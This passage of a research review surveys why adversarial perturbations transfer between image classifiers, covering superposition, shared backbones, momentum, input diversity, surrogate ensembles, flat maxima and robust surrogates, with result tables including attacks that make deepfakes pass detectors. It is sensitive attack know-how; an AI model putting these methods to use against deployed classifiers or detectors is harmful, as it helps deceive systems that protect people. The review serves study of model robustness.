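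In a network this simple, the overlaps almost completely determine how inputs become scores. Two networks with the same overlaps compute nearly the same function, so we would expect them to share weaknesses. Changing the statistics of the data changed the arrangement of features, and transfer changed with it, which is a more informative finding.

Networks can also share weaknesses without sharing the same overlaps between features. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove that an attack on the input transfers perfectly between two networks that compute the same function, even if one network's activations are a stretched or skewed version of the other's. Stretching changes the angles between features, but the readout can compensate. They also trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Pixel perturbations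 worked almost as well on new networks as on those used to make them. Perturbations added directly to the activations rarely transferred, with occasional exceptions at the first layer. The networks evidently responded to pixels in similar ways while using different internal coordinates. The test can't show whether their overlaps matched, because a rotation, which preserves overlaps, would also make attacks on the activations fail.

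### Superposition as the main cause

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the primary one.

Gorton and Lewis studied artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 activations and then try to reconstruct the features. They varied how often each feature was present across 30 networks. When features were rarer, the networks had more superposition, and attacks of the same relative size did more damage. However, vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis then used adversarial training on the same kind of network, which reduced superposition. In the two networks they examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one.

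Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real classifier, so they compared standard and robust versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a few features chosen from a large learned set. It rebuilt the robust networks' activations more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This does not establish that superposition caused the vulnerability, because robust training reduces a network's use of fragile patterns and so may leave fewer features to store.

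The autoencoder also showed that attacks activate extra features. In the last stage of ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 features on average, FGSM images 128, and PGD images 351. Gorton and Lewis attribute the increase under PGD to its greater ability to exploit interference. The extra features do not seem to help transfer, however, since one-step attacks such as FGSM usually transfer at least as well as plain many-step attacks such as PGD.

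Gorton and Lewis propose that networks tend to overlap features that rarely occur together, because such features seldom interfere with each other. Which features rarely occur together depends on the data, so separately trained networks would tend to overlap the same features. Gorton and Lewis did not measure transfer themselves.

### Agreement and disagreement with the features account

Like the view that networks share non-robust features of the data, this explanation traces transfer to patterns in the training images and predicts that networks trained on similar images will share weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a complement to the earlier accounts.

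Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the feature itself, while Stevinson and colleagues think it depends on how the network stores the feature. In their view, the same feature can be robust in a network that keeps its direction separate and brittle in one where its direction overlaps with others. The artificial task helps distinguish the two views. Its networks all learned the same labelling rule with more than 95% accuracy, so they had the same useful features available, yet only 5% of attacks transferred when the data had no correlations.

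Linear classifiers are evidence against this view, because they show that adversarial examples can transfer without superposition in a hidden layer. Logistic regression has no hidden layer, but it had the highest transfer rates in the digit experiments of Papernot and colleagues.

The relabelling experiment is inconclusive. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn correct labels from perturbed images because the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features. In the worked example, the best attack on network B adds some of the cat feature as well as the irrelevant grass. A new network trained on such images could learn from the cat part and ignore the rest. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would separate the two parts of a perturbation, then measure which part transfers and which part helps a new network learn to classify clean images.

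### From artificial tasks to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on four collections of photographs, giving each model a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation shifted the score of every class other than the original and the new one. They compared these shifts with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

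Higher correlations can also occur without a narrow layer. A heavy penalty on large weights reduced the activations of a CIFAR-10 transformer to about six effective dimensions, and the correlation rose to 0.79. With the much lighter penalty used in the main experiments, the activations had 29 effective dimensions and the correlation was 0.14. Overlap in the final layer therefore explains little about attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, though it may matter more when there are many categories.

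Reducing the crowding did not make the classifiers much safer either. Under an attack with a budget of 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. The researchers use this to argue that a general lack of capacity does not explain the vulnerability, but it also means that a network with room for every class was almost as easy to fool. Superposition in earlier layers, which the main experiments did not examine, could still be responsible.

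Networks trained from different random seeds converged on similar class arrangements. On CIFAR-10, their overlaps had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, depending on the width of the layer. These experiments examined the structure of attacks but did not test whether the attacks transferred. The similarity also disappeared when the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. After fine-tuning (further training on a new task), it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and each run arranged the classes in a different order. The researchers suggest that networks place classes close together when they confuse them, and that a nearly perfect classifier makes too few errors to shape the arrangement.

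Evidence that large models converge on the same internal representations is mixed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that better models are more alike in which inputs they place close together. But the trend is very weak under CKA, which compares the overall structure of the activations.

### Shared backbones, pretraining and training data

Another approach is to vary what two full-size classifiers have in common and measure how transfer changes. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026) does this with 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contain one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contains all four types.

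For each detector, the researchers perturbed 2,000 manipulated images with a budget of 8/255, trying to make them pass as authentic. They used AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several methods, and CW-EOT, which looks for a perturbation that still works when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or made noisy. Both attacks fooled the detector they targeted more than 99% of the time on average, but the average transfer rate to other detectors was only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT.

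For each factor, the researchers compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other factors fixed. The table gives the increase in transfer rate from sharing each factor, in percentage points.

| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

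All eight increases were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that detectors with the same backbone have similar decision boundaries near an image, while detectors trained on the same data learn similar representations or non-robust features. They also suggest that each attack exploits a different one of these similarities. They did not measure gradients or representations, so the results are consistent with the storage view but do not test it directly. They trained each combination only once, so the effect of random starting weights is unknown.

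The backbone effect combines the effects of sharing an architecture and of starting from identical weights, because in 40 of the 90 comparisons behind it, the detectors with the same backbone also had the same pretraining. The pretraining effect is easier to interpret because in 750 of its 870 comparisons, the two detectors had different backbones and could not have inherited the same weights. Even if sharing weights had raised transfer from 0% to 100% in the other 120, that would account for less than 14 points of the 21.3-point effect under CW-EOT, so learning from the same images on the same task must explain the rest. Under AutoAttack, inherited weights could explain the whole effect.

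Attacks made with surrogates that match a detector poorly can still fool it. In a stricter test, the researchers excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training images. For each image, they then picked the remaining attack that worked best, which fooled the targets 64.5% of the time on average. This figure is an upper bound, because a real attacker without access to the target could not make that choice. The remaining surrogates could still share the target's pretraining.

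When two classifiers start from the same weights, the attacker may not need a complete surrogate. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones and made about 20,000 transfer comparisons. They also tested an attack that uses only the backbone and no labels. It changes the image so that the direction of the backbone's output differs as much as possible from that for the clean image. This attack beat almost all of those made on fine-tuned surrogates and came close to white-box performance. It also beat a query attack that was limited to only ten queries per image.

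Surrogates worked best against victims whose developers had kept the backbone fixed and trained only new final layers. Attacks were much weaker when the victim's training had adjusted all the weights. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that knowing the backbone's weights is at least as useful as knowing every other detail of the victim's training. But the surrogates in that comparison started from the same backbone, so the result mainly means that the other details added little. Victims that reuse a public backbone inherit its features, its gradients and its way of storing features, so high transfer between them could be due to any of these.

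## The view that failed transfer is overfitting to the surrogate

Most research on strengthening transfer attacks relies on an analogy with training. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, proposed that making an adversarial example is like training a model, except that the attacker adjusts an image instead of weights. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out the analogy in more detail.

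| Training a classifier | Making a transfer attack |
|---|---|
| Weights | Perturbation |
| Training examples | Surrogates |
| Test examples | Victims |
| Accuracy on the training examples | Success on the surrogates |
| Accuracy on the test examples | Transfer rate |

A classifier overfits when it learns details of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. A perturbation can similarly overfit its surrogate by exploiting details that other networks do not share. This is especially likely because an attacker can adjust 150,528 colour values and usually fits them to only one surrogate. Many perturbations will fool that surrogate, and nothing in I-FGSM favours the ones that would also fool other networks.

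The overfitting analogy explains why transfer fails, but it relies on networks having some weaknesses in common. These could come from shared features, aligned gradients or similar ways of storing features. The analogy also predicts that methods for reducing overfitting in training should raise transfer rates, even though they give the attacker no new information about the victim.

### Momentum

The best-known of these methods is MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues made by adding momentum to I-FGSM. The attack keeps a running total g of the gradients, starting from zero, and moves each colour value according to the sign of the total:

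gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

Dividing by ‖ ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, gives every step's gradient the same overall size. The constant μ sets how much of the old total carries over. Transfer was highest with μ near 1, which makes g nearly a plain sum of all the scaled gradients so far.

In training, momentum carries the weights past small bumps and through narrow valleys in the loss. Dong and colleagues argue that I-FGSM gets stuck in small regions where only the surrogate is wrong, like the hole that Liu and colleagues found in their map of VGG-16. Momentum should help the attack leave such regions because it keeps a running total of gradients, in which recurring directions build up and those that keep reversing cancel out.

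The next table follows one colour value through four steps of 1.6. The gradient entries are invented, and both attacks receive the same ones.

| Step | Gradient entry | Total change under I-FGSM | Running total g | Total change under MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +1.6 | 3 | +1.6 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +3.2 |
| 3 | +2 | +1.6 | 4 | +4.8 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | +6.4 |

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks labelled correctly, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Images made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 22.8% of the time with I-FGSM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM. Both attacks fooled Inception-v3 itself every time.

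In the worked example, I-FGSM ends where it began, while MI-FGSM moves the value by 6.4, so momentum makes the perturbation larger as well as steadier. The larger size is a second possible reason for the improvement, which Dong and colleagues mention. It could account for part of MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because FGSM changes nearly every value by the full 16 and still fooled Inception-v4 only 28.2% of the time.

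### Averaging over nearby images

A network's gradient can change direction sharply between an image and a nearly identical one, as Jiang and Chen's experiment with invisible noise showed. An attack that follows the gradient at one exact point may therefore be following an accident of the surrogate. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, corrected for this by sampling the gradient at N nearby images:

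v(x) = average of ∇L(x + rᵢ, y) over N random changes rᵢ − ∇L(x, y)

Wang and He's attack follows the momentum rule but replaces the gradient ∇L(xₜ, y) with ∇L(xₜ, y) + v(xₜ₋₁). Here v is the average gradient of an image's neighbours minus the gradient at the image itself. Wang and He call it the gradient variance, although it is not a statistical variance. If the attack computed v at the current image instead of the previous one, the sum would be exactly the neighbours' average gradient. They used 20 neighbours and let each colour value vary by up to 24/255, which is 1.5 times the change allowed in the attack itself.

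The idea behind variance tuning comes from methods that speed up training. A training step usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the estimate is noisy. Variance-reduction methods correct it using information from other examples. In an attack, averaging gradients over nearby images should cancel the parts that depend on the exact image and keep the parts that persist around it. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised the success rate of the momentum attack on Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%, but each step needs 21 gradients instead of one.

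### Random resizing and padding

People who train image classifiers often crop, resize or rotate the training pictures at random, so that the network cannot rely on the exact position of every pixel. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, applied this technique, called data augmentation, to attacks. Their method, usually called DI, is

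xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(T(xₜ), y)))

At each step, T leaves the image unchanged with probability 0.5. Otherwise it enlarges the image from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 329 by 329, places it at a random position in a 330 by 330 frame, and fills the rest with zeros. The resulting gradients don't consistently reinforce a pattern that fools the surrogate only at one size and position, so the attack should favour patterns that work more generally.

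With a budget of 15/255, adversarial images made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 14.8% of the time using I-FGSM, 35.5% with DI added, 36.6% with momentum added and 63.9% with both. Adding both raised the success rate by 49.1 percentage points, more than the sum of their separate gains (42.5), which suggests that they reduce different kinds of dependence on the surrogate. DI's probability of altering the image behaves like a regularization setting in training. When Xie and colleagues altered the image at every step, transfer tended to rise and success on the surrogate tended to fall.

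Lin and colleagues gave another reason why altering the image should help. If the surrogate's loss stays about the same after an alteration T, then the alteration followed by the surrogate, f(T(x)), acts as a slightly different classifier that is about equally good. The attacker can therefore turn one surrogate into many without training any of them. Lin and colleagues did this by dividing all the colour values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, after finding that the loss on ImageNet images was stable for scales between 0.1 and 1.3. (The darkest copy, at 0.0625, falls outside that range.)

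If failed transfer is overfitting to the surrogate, alterations that change the surrogate's response more should help transfer more, provided they preserve the image's label. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that DI beat four later methods when all used the same number of altered copies. They also measured how much each method changed the score of the surrogate's top category. The average change was 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for shifting the image and 0.00039 for rescaling its colour values. DI and shifting also transferred best. This is what the overfitting analogy predicts, though the evidence is only suggestive because it covers just five methods.

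### Disrupting features in the middle layers

The last layers of a network turn its features into scores for a particular set of categories. Earlier layers are more general, so developers often reuse them when training a network for a new task. To improve transfer, several attacks therefore disrupt the surrogate's middle layers instead of directly raising its final loss.

*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021) introduced one such method, FIA. It works as follows:

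1. Make many copies of the clean image with random parts masked.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the correct label's score with respect to the activations of a middle layer. This shows how much each activation supports the label.
3. Average these gradients to get a weight wᵢ for each activation.
4. Perturb the original image so that the weighted sum of its activations, Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x′), becomes as small as possible.

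The averaging in step 3 serves the same purpose as data augmentation. Activations that respond to the object should keep their importance when part of the image is missing, while those specific to the surrogate should vary from copy to copy and cancel out.

Zhao and colleagues attacked different stages of the surrogate and found that attacks on a middle stage always transferred best, while attacks on the last stage transferred much worse than those on earlier stages. They suggest that the last stage is too specific to the network, while the first stages respond mostly to simple properties such as colour and texture.

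### Changing the gradient's path through the surrogate

ResNets consist of blocks that add a correction to their input: zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ). The first term passes along a skip connection, and the second passes through a small stack of layers called a residual module. During backpropagation, each block multiplies the gradient by 1 + f′, where 1 comes from the skip connection and f′ from the residual module. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, introduced the Skip Gradient Method (SGM), which replaces this factor with

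1 + γ · f′, where γ is between 0 and 1

The network's output stays the same, and only the gradient the attacker follows changes. Multiplying out the factors for three blocks gives eight routes for the gradient. With γ = 0.5, the route through only skip connections keeps its full weight, a route through one residual module gets half, and the route through all three gets an eighth.

In a preliminary experiment with ResNet-18, Wu and colleagues made the gradient bypass the last two residual modules entirely, which raised the share of images that fooled VGG-19 from 52.52% to 62.10%. SGM with γ = 0.5 raised attack success on Inception-v3 from 22.8% to 36.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 36.0% to 65.5% with DenseNet-201, which has many more skip connections.

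Wu and colleagues did not derive SGM from the overfitting analogy. Its closest counterpart in training is a preference for simpler models, since it gives more weight to the gradients of shorter and therefore simpler routes through the network. That would explain why SGM removes effects specific to the surrogate, but the experiments do not establish that those effects arise in the residual modules.

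### More than one surrogate

The most direct remedy for overfitting is more training data, which in this analogy means more surrogates. Dong and colleagues combined K networks by averaging their scores before the softmax:

l(x) = w₁ · l₁(x) + … + w_K · l_K(x)

The weights w add up to 1, and the attack computes its loss from the combined scores. Averaging the scores worked better than averaging the networks' probabilities or their losses. When Dong and colleagues attacked three networks together with MI-FGSM, the images fooled a fourth, Inception-v3, 87.9% of the time. Attacks on each of the three alone fooled it 53.6% to 69.8% of the time.

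The same experiments provide a good test of the overfitting explanation. If I-FGSM transfers poorly because it fits one surrogate too closely, its extra steps should become useful when it is run against several surrogates together. The table compares I-FGSM with one-step FGSM. The single-surrogate figures are averages over the three networks used in the combined attack.

| Victim | FGSM, one surrogate | I-FGSM, one surrogate | FGSM, three surrogates | I-FGSM, three surrogates |
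|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 45.7 | 72.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 28.2 | 22.1 | 39.9 | 61.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.1 | 19.4 | 35.9 | 43.5 |

With one surrogate, the extra steps reduced transfer to three of the victims and made no difference on average for the fourth, but with three surrogates they increased transfer to all four. Overfitting in training follows the same pattern, since fitting the data more closely helps more as the training set grows. Perturbation size cannot explain the result, because FGSM's perturbations are at least as large.

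Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so Gubri, Cordy and colleagues collected many surrogates from a single training run in *LGV* (2022). They took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it for five to ten more passes through the data. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, constant and high so that the weights kept moving instead of settling. They saved a copy of the network four times in each pass. The attack goes through the saved copies in random order and uses the gradient of one copy at each step, so it takes about as much computation as an attack on a single network.

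The next table gives the percentage of images that fooled three of their eight victims, including a separately trained ResNet-50.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 17.5 | 5.3 |
| Copies of it with random noise in the weights | 60.6 | 22.9 | 6.6 |
| One network with the average of the saved weights | 84.9 | 44.2 | 12.2 |
| The saved copies in turn | 95.4 | 69.3 | 25.3 |

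Even random noise in the weights improved transfer, though only if the amount was right, while random noise in the gradients did not. The attack therefore benefits from variation in the surrogate itself, as the analogy predicts, and not from just any randomness. But variation explains only part of LGV's success, because a single network with the averaged weights also did far better than the original. The extra training evidently moved the weights to a region that makes better surrogates.

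LGV alone beat every combination of momentum, DI, SGM and a fourth method on all eight victim models. Adding SGM to LGV reduced transfer to the other ResNet-50 from 95.4% to 86.9%, while adding DI and momentum raised transfer to Inception-v3 from 25.3% to 45.4%. Gubri and colleagues suggest that SGM is a crude substitute for varying the weights, and that DI and momentum correct problems that LGV does not.

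### Results on a common benchmark

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares these methods under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Its averages cover 13 models, including the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools. The last column gives the averages without the surrogate.

| Attack | What it adds | Average over all 13 models | Average over the 12 victims |
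|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Nothing | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| DI | Random resizing and padding | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| Variance tuning | Gradients of nearby images | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| MEF | A search for flat regions of high loss | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| OPS | Many image alterations combined with random perturbations | 91.2 | 90.4 |

Including the surrogate in the average inflates the results of weak attacks most, adding 6 percentage points for I-FGSM and less than 1 for OPS. The rows for DI and variance tuning also include momentum, so each method's own contribution is its difference from MI-FGSM.

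SGM, also run with momentum, averages 46.5% over the 13 models. FIA's individual results average 41.0%, barely better than momentum alone, although the average printed in the benchmark is 38.6%. In tests by Zhao and colleagues with the same surrogate and budget, FIA fooled Inception-v3 88.4% of the time, compared with 40.2% in the benchmark. They ran each attack until it converged, whereas the benchmark stops after ten steps. But the plain attack also did better in their tests, 43.6% against 17.7%, so the number of steps is probably not the only difference.

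A momentum attack that uses an ordinary ensemble of four convolutional networks as surrogates has an average success rate of 66.8% across 13 models, but that average includes the four surrogates. On the other nine models, the attack averages 52.2%, compared with 27.7% when ResNet-50 is the only surrogate. More surrogates therefore help even when the victims are transformers or defended systems that differ from all the surrogates.

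OPS is the most informative case. It fools ResNet-50 99.8% of the time, about as often as I-FGSM does, but its average success rate on the other models is four times as high. Evidently, a perturbation can fool the surrogate without being specific to it. ResNet-50's gradients contained enough information to fool even ViT on most images, but I-FGSM did not use it. This is strong evidence that plain attacks often fail to transfer because of how they work, not because the models lack shared weaknesses.

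The analogy is less successful at predicting which surrogates are best. It suggests that an attack should transfer better from a surrogate whose outputs resemble the victim's, because training examples that resemble the test data are usually the most useful. Zhao and colleagues compared five ways of modifying a ResNet-50 surrogate, with DenseNet-121 as the victim. The best, IAA, replaces the network's sharp-cornered activation functions with smooth ones and rescales its residual modules. It raised transfer from 79.6% to 99.5%, but the modified network labelled only 34.9% of the clean images correctly, and its outputs differed more from the victim's than the original network's did. Similarity on clean images is evidently a poor predictor of whether two networks respond to the same perturbations.

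### Why more steps can reduce transfer

Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from one to ten and found that I-FGSM's success on other networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They took this as proof that I-FGSM overfits. But they also made each step smaller as the number of steps grew, so that the step sizes always added up to the perturbation budget. Smaller steps can partly cancel each other, so the decline reflects both overfitting and smaller total perturbations. The comparison between one and three surrogates is better evidence of overfitting, because there the extra steps raised transfer even though the perturbations were smaller.

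Momentum attacks can still overfit if they run for too many steps. Zhao and colleagues found that these attacks reached their best transfer within ten steps and could then get worse, while attacks from the other families had often not converged after the few steps used in earlier studies. Repeated fitting to the same data could explain this difference, since a momentum attack uses the same surrogate and the same version of the image at every step, whereas DI keeps supplying new versions.

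Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, ran 150 steps without losing transfer. Their attack changes the compressed code that an image generator's encoder makes from the picture, then decodes the result back into pixels. To prevent overfitting, they averaged the loss over four randomly resized and cropped versions at each step and smoothed the change to the code every ten steps. Images made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled eight other networks 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 82.2% for the best other attack tested. The comparison is not quite even, because the attack penalises pixel changes above 16/255 but does not rule them out. The result still shows that a long attack can transfer well if the attacker keeps varying the surrogate's input.

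### Flat and sharp maxima

Researchers often explain overfitted perturbations by the shape of the loss around the perturbed image. A maximum of the loss is sharp if the loss drops quickly when the image changes slightly, and flat if it stays high. Many studies of training have linked better performance on new data to flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The usual explanation is that the loss on new data has roughly the same shape as the training loss but is slightly shifted, so weights at a flat minimum still give a low loss after the shift.

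Gubri and colleagues conjecture in *LGV* that a surrogate's loss and a victim's loss are shifted relative to each other. Suppose the surrogate's loss has a sharp peak of 10 that falls to 1 at a certain distance, and a broad peak of 7 that falls only to 6 at the same distance. If the victim's loss is the same surface shifted by that distance, the victim's loss is 1 for an image at the sharp peak and 6 for an image at the broad peak. An ordinary attack selects the sharp peak because the surrogate's loss is higher there.

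Some attacks look for flat maxima directly. One of them, RAP, chooses the image x′ within the budget that achieves

max over x′ of [ min over n of L(x′ + n, y) ]

where n is a further small change. The inner part finds the neighbour with the lowest loss, and the outer part makes even that loss as high as possible. MEF, the best of the benchmark's methods that modify only the gradient calculation, also considers the worst nearby images. The second best, PGN, penalises steep gradients and averages 70.6%.

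These results do not settle whether flatness causes transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced MEF, both acknowledge that the link lacks a theoretical basis. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) later proved an upper limit on how badly an attack can fail to transfer. The limit depends on both flatness and how much the surrogate and the victim differ, so a flat maximum guarantees little if the victim's loss has a different shape.

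Some of the benchmark results also cast doubt on this view. RAP explicitly searches for flat regions but averages 53.6%, about the same as variance tuning at 52.7%. GNP, another attack that penalises steep gradients, averages only 43.6%, 27 points below PGN. Either these attacks reach very different degrees of flatness or something else about them matters more. The benchmark did not measure flatness, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

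Averaging over neighbours is also hard to separate from flatness. The average of the gradients at many nearby images is the gradient of their average loss. An attack that follows it therefore moves towards regions where the loss is high on average, and a sharp peak adds little to that average. Variance tuning thus tends towards flat maxima, although Wang and He designed it to steady the gradient. A better test would compare perturbations that have the same size and surrogate loss, take the same amount of computation, and differ only in how flat the loss is around them.

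Flatness alone is also not enough. Gubri and colleagues point out that a surrogate whose gradients had vanished completely would have the flattest possible loss but would be useless for making attacks.

The closest thing to a causal test concerns how flat the surrogate's loss is when its weights change, as opposed to when the perturbed image changes. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100. For all nine victim models, the best surrogate came from epochs 51 to 55. Sharpness with respect to the weights dropped abruptly after each cut in the learning rate and then slowly rose again, while transfer slowly declined. When they moved the cut to a different epoch, the peak in transfer moved with it, unless the cut came too early in training.

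Earlier studies proposed that partly trained surrogates have an advantage because networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. To test this, Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates on two datasets from Ilyas and colleagues, one built to contain mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. If that explanation were right, transfer from the non-robust surrogate should have kept rising during training. Instead, transfer from both surrogates peaked at about the same points and then fell. This counts against that explanation of early stopping, but not against the broader view that networks share non-robust features.

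They then trained surrogates to have flat minima by minimising the highest loss within a large neighbourhood of the current weights. Transfer rose by up to 47 percentage points over the best partly trained surrogate, while accuracy on clean images stayed about the same. Because they changed flatness deliberately, this is better evidence than a correlation that flatness improves transfer. But the training method may also have changed which features the network learned, so flatness may not be the only cause.

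## Whether a robust surrogate transfers better

Studies disagree about whether adversarially training the surrogate helps transfer attacks. In December 2025, Awad and colleagues reported that robust surrogates were better than standard ones. A November 2025 study found no consistent link between a defended surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. In a third experiment, robust surrogates did far worse against an ordinary victim. Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are separated by degree of robustness, attack budget and type of victim.

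### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) supported the idea that robustness could help an attacker. It compared a standard ResNet-50 with nine adversarially trained versions. The limits on each perturbation's overall length during training ranged from 0.01 to 5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, changes each by less than 0.07 on the 0–255 scale, so a network trained at that level is barely robust.

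The experiment used a 300-step targeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack combined the Logit loss with momentum, random resizing and a blurred gradient. The table shows the percentage of attacks in which the victim model gave the chosen label. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions.

| Surrogate's training budget (length) | Average of eight convolutional victims | ViT | CLIP |
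|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 43.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

All the victims were standard networks. The convolutional networks were easiest to fool from a surrogate trained at about 0.1, and the transformers from somewhat more robust surrogates. The best level of robustness also depends on the attack. With cross-entropy in place of the Logit loss, the average success rate against the convolutional networks was 12.8% for the standard surrogate, 53.5% at 0.1 and 61.2% at 1.

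Springer and colleagues had earlier found that a slightly robust network shares many features with standard networks, and they attribute the peak to this overlap. With stronger training, the surrogate stops using so many fragile features that its attacks no longer disturb the ones standard victim networks depend on.

To test this, they altered one image until the surrogate's last internal layer responded to it as to a second image, then measured how similar the victim's responses to the two images were. For VGG-16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 with a standard surrogate, 0.53 with one trained at 0.1, and 0.33 again at 5. This rise and fall roughly matched the attack results, which supports the explanation but doesn't show which features the networks share.

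### Smoothness gained and similarity lost

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* explains the same peak geometrically, through two properties that adversarial training changes in opposite directions. One is smoothness, or how little the gradient changes as the image changes, and the other is how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the victim's.

Adversarial training should make a network smoother because it lowers the highest loss within the training budget ε. For a well-fitted training image, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so a second-order approximation gives

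highest loss ≈ loss on the clean image + ½ · σ · ε²

where σ is the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. Lowering the left side therefore penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the budget.

The researchers trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. As the training budget grew from zero, curvature dropped quickly and then levelled off, while the surrogates' gradients became steadily less aligned with those of standard victims. Transfer rose and then fell, as one would expect if the gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of alignment at first but not later.

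They suggest that alignment falls because adversarial training changes the data. The perturbed images lie outside the normal range of photographs, and networks trained on different data should have less similar gradients. To test this, they changed the training data in other ways. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels, and label smoothing moves some probability from the correct label to the others. All three reduced alignment substantially. Masking out patches, which doesn't change the labels, reduced it less.

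Label smoothing also made the surrogates smoother, but attacks crafted on them transferred worse, so smoothness alone is not enough to improve transfer. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, strong label smoothing lowered the success rate against VGG-16 from 42.3% to 28.0%.

Adversarial training is not the best way to produce a surrogate whose attacks transfer. The researchers also trained surrogates with a penalty on how fast the scores change with the pixels, combined with a method that seeks flat minima in the weights. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, attacks from these surrogates fooled four standard victims 81.0% of the time on average, compared with 57.0% for adversarially trained surrogates and 55.2% for standard ones. The penalty may make a network slightly robust, but the comparison suggests that resistance to attack is not what makes a surrogate useful.

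### The case for robust surrogates

Awad and colleagues trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255, using a form of adversarial training that needs less compute because it updates the weights and the perturbation from the same backward pass. For the transfer test, they chose four small surrogates (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger victims, each in a standard and a robust version.

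Their attack, MIG, adds momentum to integrated gradients. At each step it averages the surrogate's gradients over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and multiplies each pixel's average gradient by that pixel's value. They attacked 2,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the victims' average accuracy as a percentage, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

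| Images | Standard victims | Robust victims |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Attacked from standard surrogates | 32.9 | 48.1 |
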